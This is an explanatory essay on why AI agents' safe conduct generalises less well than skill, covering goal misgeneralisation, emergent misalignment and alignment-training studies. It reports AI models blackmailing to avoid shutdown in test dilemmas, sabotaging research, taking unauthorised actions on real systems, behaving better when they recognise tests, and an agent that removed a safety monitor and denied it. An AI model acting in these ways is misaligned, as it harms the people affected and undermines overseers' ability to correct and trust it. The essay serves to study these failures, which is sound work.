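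In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show, through road testing alone, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The test roads and weather would also have to resemble those where people will use the cars.

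Simulated situations cost less to test than real ones. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI agents to create unusual situations for safety work. These can reveal hazards that the developers missed, but passing them does not by itself bound the failure rate on real roads, because they come from the generator's distribution.

Researchers have begun to assess language models against these standards. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and two co-authors assessed proposals to let language models help control cars. They found ordinary engineering problems that ISO 21448 covers, such as slow responses, and problems specific to language models that fall under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI in road vehicles. They concluded that the proposals face significant challenges when safety depends on reacting in real time.

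### Where an open-ended agent breaks the scheme

The road-vehicle approach relies on engineers being able to describe most of the relevant driving conditions, such as roads, weather, speed and other traffic, and to count exposure in miles. An agent that accepts any written request has no comparable list of conditions. Pan and colleagues suggest counting hours of work or tool calls instead of miles, but one tool call may read a calendar and another may pay an invoice, so a million calls without a failure could be very weak evidence of reliability.

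Limiting what the agent can do is easier than limiting what people can ask of it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an endless generated landscape may exist only in a simulator that researchers can reset, while one short command can affect a real bank or hospital. An operational design domain for such an agent could therefore list the tools, accounts and amounts of money it may use, and this list can be complete even though the possible requests are endless.

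For the phone company's agent, Huang designed a gate, a separate program that checks each action before it happens, and replayed the recorded runs through it. The gate rejected all 30 attempts to restore a line after the agent had seen that the contract had ended. As long as every action passes through the gate and the gate can access the contract record, the agent can't restore a line whose contract has ended, however unfamiliar the request. But a gate can only refuse actions, so it can't make the agent run a diagnostic after a repair.

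Adding the gate also creates a new system. After a refusal, the agent has to continue from a point that never occurred in the 456 runs, so Huang doesn't apply the earlier results for the other 19 rules to the new system. A safety measure that is certain to prevent one failure can leave the developer with less evidence about other failures until someone tests the agent again.

Ordinary changes have the same effect. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional safety arguments assume that the system and the evidence about it are fairly stable and that people manage any changes, and autonomous AI systems challenge all three assumptions. Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, prompt, tools or workflow changes. A developer who replaces the model every month would need to run 300 new tests each month without a failure to keep claiming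 a failure rate below 1%. An agent that keeps notes between tasks also changes its own input, so its working conditions can drift away from those it was tested in, even without an update.

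## Whether safe conduct carries over to new tasks as well as skill does

A gate can block some of an agent's harmful actions, but the safety of the actions it allows still depends on the agent. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to carry parcels to twenty shelves without passing close to people, and its owner sends it to a new one. It may find the shelf easily and still drive through an area where people are working, because finding shelves and keeping clear of people are separate things to learn.

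Research on agents has often found that safe behaviour carries over to new tasks less well than skill does, according to Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They ask whether training methods are to blame or whether safe behaviour is inherently harder to carry over. They conclude that this inherent difficulty is at least part of the reason, and support the conclusion with a theorem and three sets of experiments.

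### Avoiding risks and handling them

Slutzky and colleagues divide safety into two parts. *Risk avoidance* means staying out of situations that are off limits, such as a restricted area or a spot next to something fragile. *Risk handling* means coping with trouble that arrives anyway, such as a gust of wind or a phishing message. Formally, the designer bans a set of states that the agent must never enter. The designer also specifies a set of disturbances to how the environment responds, and none of them may reduce the agent's total reward by much.

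To compare safety with skill, the researchers use *imitation learning*, in which a student learns to reproduce a teacher's actions. One student copies a safe teacher. The other copies an "unsafe" teacher, which does the same tasks while ignoring safety. The researchers then give both students new tasks and measure each student's *imitation error*, which is how far its actions are from what its own teacher would have done.

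They don't compare rewards, because safety requirements change how much reward an agent can earn. A robot that takes a detour around people arrives later, so it would earn less than a reckless one even if it copied its teacher perfectly.

### How sharply the right action changes

When a robot can drive straight to its target, moving the target by ten centimetres moves the best route by at most ten centimetres. If the robot has to avoid a patch of floor on the way, the same small move can switch the best route from the left side of the patch to the right, so two nearly identical tasks can need very different actions.

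The *Lipschitz constant* measures this sensitivity. If f(θ) is the right behaviour for task θ, the constant is the smallest number L for which

‖f(θ₁) − f(θ₂)‖ ≤ L × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

holds for every pair of tasks. The double bars stand for distance, so L is the most that the right behaviour can change for each unit of change in the task. If a new task lies within distance δ of a trained one, an agent that repeats what it did on the trained task will be off by at most L × δ. A large L weakens that guarantee.

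Slutzky and colleagues calculate with a simple kind of control problem:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ

Here x is how far a machine is from where it should be, u is the correction the agent applies, and w is a disturbance. The task is a matrix Q, which sets the penalty for being off target, and a fixed matrix R sets the price of corrections. For each task, the best agent applies the correction u = Kx, where K depends on Q. The unsafe version, K_unsafe, is best when disturbances are random and average out to zero. The safe version, K_safe, is best against the worst possible series of disturbances of a given total size, such as gusts that all push the same way. The theorem covers only risk handling. Under three technical conditions, it states that

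Lip(K_safe) ≥ [ α³ / ( ‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖) ) ] × Lip(K_unsafe)

The *alignment factor* α lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when A and B both have their strongest effect in the direction where corrections are easiest. If the coefficient in square brackets is above 1, the safe behaviour provably changes more sharply from task to task than the unsafe behaviour does.

In the simplest case, A, B and R are single numbers. With B = R = 1, the alignment factor is 1 and the coefficient is 1/(6A). When A = 0.05, the coefficient is about 3.3, so the safe constant is at least 3.3 times as large. When A = 0.2, the coefficient is 0.83, and the theorem no longer guarantees a gap. One technical condition also requires A to be below about 0.26, so the theorem does not apply to machines with a larger A, which settle more slowly by themselves.

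A missing guarantee doesn't mean a missing gap. In this one-number case both controllers have exact formulas, whose steepest slopes are

1 / (1 − A) for the safe controller and A / (1 − A²) for the unsafe one

Their ratio is (1 + A)/A, which is 21 when A = 0.05 and 6 when A = 0.2. The theorem therefore understates the difference considerably. Slutzky and colleagues found the same tendency in random four-dimensional systems. Their estimate of the safe constant was consistently larger, including when the coefficient was below 1 and when the technical conditions did not hold.

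The exact formulas also show a weakness in using the Lipschitz constant to measure difficulty. The constant reflects only the steepest stretch, however short it is. If the penalty q runs from 0 to 1 and A = 0.05, the safe controller changes steeply until q reaches about 0.05, then stays the same for the remaining 95% of the range. The coefficient also becomes very large only when A is very small, when the machine returns to its target almost unaided and a controller has little to do.

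A sharp change is a problem mainly for an agent that relies on resemblance to trained tasks. In SCAN, adding one word to "jump left" to make "jump around left" turns two actions into eight. This would mislead the lookup agent, but the rule agent gets it right because the rule for "around" is short, even though its effect is large. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that the constant stands in for the difficulty of generalising, and that they rely on earlier research for the link between the two. So their theorem explains why safe behaviour should be hard to carry over by analogy with similar tasks, but it doesn't rule out an agent learning a general rule for safe behaviour.

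### Copying a safe teacher

The experiments measure generalisation directly. The table gives average imitation errors, which are comparable only within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Trained tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, unlimited data | safe | 0 | 1,266 |
| | unsafe | 0 | 14 |
| Linear control, limited data | safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | safe (avoids banned regions) | 0.61 | 145 |
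| | safe (handles disturbances) | 0.71 | 194 |
| | unsafe | 0.33 | 25 |
| Customer records | safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

With unlimited data, the student matches its teacher exactly on every trained task, so further practice on those tasks could not help. Its error on new tasks is still about 90 times as large with the safe teacher as with the unsafe one.

The quadcopter is a simulated four-rotor drone that must fly to a given point. One safe teacher steers around randomly placed cubes that the drone must not enter, and the other has trained against a force that pushes the drone in the most damaging way. The safe teachers' students had about twice the error of the student without a safe teacher on trained targets, and six to eight times its error on new ones.

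The customer-records experiment is the closest to the agents that companies use. Two students, both small language models (LLaMA-3.2 with one billion parameters), were trained on tasks in a text version of a web browser, such as creating an account for a customer. One learned from GPT-5.2 with safety requirements in its prompt, such as telling the user before saving personal information and warning them about an invalid email address. The other learned from GPT-5.2 without those requirements. The two students did about equally well on trained tasks. On new tasks, error rose by 57% for the student with the safe teacher and by 7% for the other.

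The comparison is clean because within each setting the students differ only in their teacher. But the gap in the language-model experiment is far smaller than in the others, and its one-billion-parameter model is much weaker than the agents people now rely on. The paper's description of what the student received includes the task, the browser pages and its own past commands, but not the safety requirements, so the student apparently had to infer them from the teacher's behaviour. A company can give its agent the rules in writing, which may make them easier to apply to a new task.

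The imitation error also doesn't measure harm. A drone can stray from its teacher's path without hitting anything, and even a small deviation can cause a collision. Slutzky and colleagues tested only students that learned by imitation, not agents that learn from the consequences of their own actions.

Even with these limits, the results matter for testing because an agent that behaves safely on new runs of a trained task may still behave unsafely on a new task, even if it can do the new task well. Developers therefore need held-out tasks that test safety separately from skill. Slutzky and colleagues doubt that more training on a subset of tasks will be enough. They suggest looking for ways to represent tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between them.

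### Teaching the reasons

The student in the customer-records experiment saw what a careful agent does without learning why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested what happens when the training includes reasons. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model is handling a company's email and learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person in charge of the shutdown is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Two other tests give it a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

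At the time, almost all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this left a gap, and that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AIs that misbehave. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Some of the model's good conduct evidently depended on the name.

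They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved on average across the three tests. The amounts are in tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, usually words or parts of words.

| Added training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| similar dilemmas in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
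| more examples of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row shows an AI behaving correctly in a situation very like the test, yet misconduct fell by only seven points. To get examples with better reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its answers, for instance to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training, so the new model learned to reason this way without being told to. (The reasoning was part of the visible answer. The model's private reasoning was switched off.)

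The advice examples are less like the test. In them, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight, and asks Claude what to do. Claude only gives advice. Training on these conversations still changed how the model acted when it had something to gain itself and the tools to get it. This training achieved the same result as the largest set of dilemmas that were more like the test, using about 1/28 as much text.

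The subject of the examples mattered less than the quality of the answers. Claude wrote the advice in several steps. In the last step, it rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's long description of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

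Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had nearly eliminated misconduct on the test itself, but it did not reduce misconduct in the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall result in the audit. A developer who used only the original test would have rated the two models equally good. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

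### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues then used training data that was less like the test. Before teaching a model to hold conversations, they trained it on AI-written documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because they come from a different starting model and a single test. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the measure.

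A model could learn to recite such documents without acting on them, just as the robot models in RoboFollow learned to treat instructions as labels. The researchers checked for this by comparing models trained on different mixtures. Those that recalled the constitution better also tended to answer open questions in line with it and to blackmail less, so they had learned more than recitation. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and so did Claude Opus 4.5, a finished Anthropic product.

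Models that started with this training kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning on safety tasks. Scores on the dilemmas also improved somewhat faster when the researchers made this later stage more varied, by adding tool descriptions to conversations about harmful requests and using a wider range of background instructions. The tools were no use for the requests, so the model never practised using them.

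These results are encouraging evidence that good conduct can carry over a long way, from giving advice to taking action. But they come from one company's models and a few invented scenarios, and nobody knows exactly why the methods work. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating.

Slutzky's safe teacher most resembles the examples in which the AI resists temptation. In both cases the student sees correct actions on a limited set of tasks, and the benefit carries over poorly. An explanation may help because it applies to many tasks at once, which would make it one way to simplify the relationship between a task and its safe execution. This is a guess, since nobody has run Slutzky's comparison with a teacher who gives reasons. Explanations might also fail with a small model, because they can draw on knowledge of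 ethics only if the model has it, and Claude had already been trained on a great deal of writing about ethics.

### Conduct outside the tests

Anthropic's later experience shows that the problem is far from solved. Lindsey, who leads research at Anthropic on the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended goals and conduct, often generalises poorly. Lindsey reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions Claude models that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they knew were not allowed.

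Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a mistake in the test set-up gave them internet access. In a fourth, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blames weak operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

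By May 2026, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 was probably trained with them too. If so, that training didn't carry over well enough to this situation. The testers had deliberately turned off the safeguards against cyber misuse, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see such behaviour. But they do show that the model's hacking skill worked on real systems when its restraint failed.

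The size of the problem is hard to judge because models can recognise tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test and almost never failed it. Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, discusses an experiment in which Anthropic altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less aware of being evaluated. The model's rate of misconduct rose from 0% to about 8%, so part of its perfect score had come from recognising the test.

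More favourable evidence comes from failures that are easy to define. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours. However, the improvement carried over to new tests of the same fault, which is a smaller change than moving from giving advice to taking action. Developers also have to know about a fault before they can use this approach to reduce it.

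### Judgment where instructions run out

AI companies increasingly depend on safe conduct carrying over to new tasks, because they want agents to use judgment in cases their instructions don't mention. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in situations that instructions don't explicitly address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

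OpenAI's Model Spec now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the aim is for models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations. The Spec keeps firm safety boundaries and a *chain of command*, which settles whose instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

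An agent that understands the purpose of its instructions, like one that follows general rules, can handle cases that a list of forbidden actions leaves out. Suppose an assistant is told never to email a customer's address to outsiders, and someone asks it to put the address in a shared calendar. A list may not mention calendars, but an agent that understands why the instruction exists can see that the calendar could expose the address too. But an agent with more room for judgment can also use it badly, and the developer can't check its judgment on cases nobody has thought of.

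Writing a value down doesn't make a model follow it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" its rulebook, the Spec, and that it is testing new ways of training them on the values. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

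The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions of OpenAI's Model Spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations lead to the same conclusion. If honesty, care and the user's wishes all favour the same reply, a model can learn the reply without learning which should take priority when they conflict. Developers who want to teach priorities need examples in which these values favour different actions, just as testers need scenarios in which following the instruction differs from taking the shortcut.

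### Do skills or good values carry further?

The experiments bear on an older dispute about more capable AI systems. In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that skills will generalise much further than good values, and called the moment when this happens the "sharp left turn". The main argument is that the world corrects mistakes of skill. An agent with false beliefs about bridges will build bridges that fall down, whatever its goals are, so it has a reason to improve its beliefs. Nothing comparable corrects an agent whose goals are slightly wrong, since it can pursue them successfully. Soares compared this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants. Human abilities turned out to work in places where humans had not evolved, such as the surface of the Moon, but people also began to use contraception to avoid having children.

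The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued the opposite in 2024, saying that values should carry over further than skill because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. For example, most people who can tell that a bridge has collapsed could not build one. Language models' training data also includes vast amounts of text about what people approve of, so the models acquire a good grasp of human values early, before they can do much in the world.

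Much of the disagreement is about whether a model that understands human values very well will act on them. Pessimists also worry about the effects of training. *Returning to ARC* describes how a sufficiently capable system might drift towards ambitious long-term goals during training. If acting well in training served those goals, training would reinforce the drift, and further training might make the system smarter without correcting its goals. Developers have only crude tools for controlling how models generalise, so they might have few ways to fix the problem.

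People can have this worry and still think well of current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

Slutzky's results support the pessimists on a narrow point, because under matched conditions the ability to do a task carried over better than the ability to do it safely. But the students were copying precautions. A drone that avoids banned cubes has no values, good or bad, so the results don't show whether a model that cares about people's safety would lose that concern on a new task. They do show that good values would not be enough, because an agent also needs the skill to work out what safe behaviour requires in each new case.

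Kutasov's results are evidence that good conduct can carry over to situations far from the training. They also give some support to Millidge's view, because models that knew the constitution better tended to behave better. However, later reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of the constitution without improving their answers to open questions about values, so better knowledge doesn't always bring better conduct. The study also didn't measure whether any skill spread as widely from the same training, so it can't show whether values or skills carry over further. Lindsey's assessment and the cybersecurity incidents suggest that good conduct can fail to carry over, but they are observations of finished models, in which many kinds of training are mixed together.

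A more direct test would train one agent, then give it tasks less and less like those it was trained on, measuring each time whether it can still do the task and whether it still does it acceptably. If skill failed first, new situations would mostly produce harmless incompetence, but the agent would be both capable and unsafe in a range of situations if conduct failed first. This can happen through *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent competently pursues a goal that fitted its training but was not the intended one.

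No such test would settle the dispute about the most capable systems. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. Developers need the AI to behave well in those situations too, but they have to do most of their training and testing where a failure would be harmless. Even a very long record of good behaviour in harmless situations does almost nothing to rule out bad behaviour in dangerous ones, because an AI that can tell the two apart could behave differently in each.

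## When an agent applies the wrong rule in a new situation

Generalising well is good only if the agent has learned the right rule. Suppose a delivery robot trains in buildings where the reception desk is always beside the main door. It might learn to take parcels to the desk or to leave them by the door. If it learns the door rule and then works in a building where the desk is upstairs, it will find the door easily, follow its rule and leave every parcel in the wrong place.

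Better generalisation can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring those results. More accurate predictions would normally help the agent in new situations, but if its scoring is systematically biased, they make it better at reaching the wrong result.

### A wrong goal or a lost skill

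The delivery robot's mistake is an example of goal misgeneralisation, because the robot competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted its training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task. As a provisional test, they ask whether a new prompt or a little extra training would get the agent to do that task well. "Goal" here only describes behaviour, so an agent can have one without wanting anything.

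One example shows how applying the wrong rule differs from losing a skill. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training it could often follow an expert partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent still steered skilfully round the obstacles, but it followed its partner from one penalty to the next. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. It scored well below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

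Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, express the distinction as a calculation. For a recorded path τ, they compare two probabilities:

- p_agent(τ), the probability of the path if something was heading for a goal, averaged over the possible goals
- p_device(τ), the probability of the path if something was following a fixed table of reactions, averaged over the possible tables

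If the reward is low and p_agent(τ) is larger on average, they call it goal misgeneralisation. They tried this on paths that a program had generated in a simple grid:

| Path | Probability that it was heading for a goal |
|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Wanders from a new starting point until it meets a memorised route | 0.0674 |
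| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

An observer can use the calculation to identify the memorised route, but to tell the right goal from the wrong one, they have to know what the agent was supposed to do. Langosco and colleagues also note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large, complex environments.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. The coin was the only source of reward and was always at the far right, next to a wall, so the agent earned the same reward whether it learned to get the coin or to go right.

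The researchers then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the monsters and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

The agent could have been heading for the wall rather than simply going right. To find out, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going. By contrast, the part of the system that estimates future reward had learned to give its highest estimates at the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them.

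Success rates can hide this kind of failure, because an agent that runs to the right will often bump into a coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that only ran and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters. Without that comparison, the agent's success rate could be mistaken for a sign that it had partly learned the goal. Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment, and their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

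Varying the coin's position slightly during training helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often in the test. Shah and colleagues varied its position only within the last fifth of the level, and the agent could then find coins anywhere in the level. Small variations helped less in a maze where the agent had to find cheese in the top right corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

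Developers have to know what to vary, though. CoinRun's training levels already differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the end. Developers may also struggle to guess which rule an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had never separated colour from shape, so both choices were equally consistent with that training.

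In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. But the agent had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, so when keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Goal misgeneralisation would be easier to manage if developers could predict which goal an agent would learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this from an agent's training history. They trained 108 agents to find an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 trials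 for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

The agents had never practised choosing between two possible goals, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. In 89.73% of the pairs they had left out of the calculation, not counting near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

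Shape usually attracted the agents more than colour did. Crosses attracted them most, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least. Agents also kept pursuing earlier goals. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still went for blue objects and diamonds. If both goals were red, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for red and taught it much less about the new shape.

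Brown and Young's prediction method, *latent policy gradients*, describes an agent by ten numbers, w, instead of the 4.8 million in its network. Let φ list an object's features. The object's value to the agent is v = φ · Sw, where the table S records how easily the network picks up each feature and how far it confuses one with another. The higher v is, the more likely the agent is to go for the object. Training on a goal raises its value to a fixed target, 1/τ. If there are no other objects and training runs to completion, the change is

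w_new = w_old + [ (1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] × Sᵀφ

The numerator is the value the goal still lacks. If the agent already values one of the goal's features, the numerator is small, so the agent learns little about the other features.

For a simple example, suppose that all features are equally easy to learn, the network confuses none of them, every value starts at 0 and the target is 2:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
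|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red crosses only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After both stages, the agent values a blue diamond at 1 and a blue cross at 0.5. It would probably choose the diamond, even though its latest training was on crosses. The real networks picked up crosses more easily than diamonds, so their numbers would differ.

Brown and Young added agents that had trained with distracting objects, for a total of 298, and fitted one set of 57 parameters to all of them. The method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again without near-ties, and in 79.03% when they ignored trials in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures are for the agents used to fit the parameters. For agents left out of the fitting, they report the average gap between predicted and observed choices, measured by KL divergence,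 where 0 is perfect. This gap was 0.153, almost the same as the 0.151 for fitted agents. A method that treats every outcome as equally likely had a gap of 0.368.

The method also worked on longer training than it was fitted to. With parameters fitted to agents trained on one goal, the gap for agents trained on two was 0.185. A version that considered only the latest goal had a gap of 0.264, so the earlier goal mattered. The order of the goals mattered less, since a version that ignored it did nearly as well as the full method.

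This is good evidence that misplaced goals are predictable in a small, well-understood world. But Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages, and trained each agent only once. They also assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. A frontier language model goes through many more stages, and nobody has a complete list of the features that might attract it. Still, the study gives developers a reason not to assume that a final round of safety training will replace everything the model learned before.

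### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models, too, can learn something broader than their developers intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this effect, which they first reported in 2025, *emergent misalignment*.

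Training on the same insecure code did not make the model broadly hostile when the user in the examples asked for flawed code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. The original examples fit both the narrow rule "write flawed code" and the wider rule "harm the person you are helping".

Betley and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation because the bad behaviour is diffuse and doesn't serve any one goal. The training also differed, since the CoinRun agent received correct rewards and GPT-4o learned from bad examples. In both cases, though, the examples didn't establish how broadly the lesson applied. Broad generalisation can also be useful, as when Anthropic taught Claude to give principled advice and Claude's own conduct improved.

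Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), is that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character, or "persona", already present in the model. Others attribute it to the intent implied by the data, or to the training process itself. These explanations are based on different models and data, so nobody has been able to test them against one another.

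Some recent work tries to explain emergent misalignment by studying the model before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines which inputs the original model represents in similar ways. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that emergent misalignment partly follows connections already present in the model, even if those connections surprise people.

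The effect is stronger in some models than in others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, but got inconsistent results from open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. A single misalignment rate also may not show how a model's behaviour has changed. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

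### Three agents and one instruction

Suppose a company tells an AI assistant to delete the drafts in its legal folder and keep the signed contracts. In training, the assistant did this job for the sales and purchasing folders, where every draft was a Word document and every signed contract was a PDF. The legal folder also has some signed contracts in Word and some drafts in PDF.

| What the agent learned | What it does | What the user finds |
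|---|---|---|
| A memorised instruction | Repeats the job it learned for the sales folder | An unchanged legal folder, and drafts missing from sales |
| The right rule | Looks for signatures and deletes the unsigned documents | The signed contracts |
| The wrong rule, "delete Word documents" | Deletes every Word document in the legal folder | A tidy folder of PDFs, with some contracts missing |

The memorising agent fails most often, getting nearly every new folder wrong. The agent with the wrong rule fails only where the file type and the signature don't match. The agent with the right rule should fail least, although it might still misread a signature.

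The wrong rule does the most damage in this example, because a draft is usually easier to replace than a signed contract. It is also the hardest to notice. The user can see at once that the memorising agent has left the legal folder untouched, and will probably stop relying on it. The agent with the wrong rule reports that it has deleted the drafts, and perhaps nobody will check until someone needs a missing contract.

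The wrong rule is also harder to catch in testing than memorisation. A test on any new folder would expose the memorising agent, but it would expose the wrong rule only if the folder contained a signed Word document or a draft in PDF. A tester who has always seen the usual file types may not think to include one.

### Does a memorising agent fail more safely?

If an agent is going to fail, it is arguably safer for it to have memorised its instructions. Langosco and colleagues make a similar argument about skill. They say an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations. The agent that followed the anti-expert did worse than one that moved at random, which supports their argument.

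The argument works best for an agent that stops or wanders when it doesn't recognise an instruction. The memorising assistant instead deleted files from the wrong folder, and the robot model π0.5 often moved smoothly to where an object used to be. Moving smoothly to the wrong place could be worse than not moving if a person or a hot stove is nearby.

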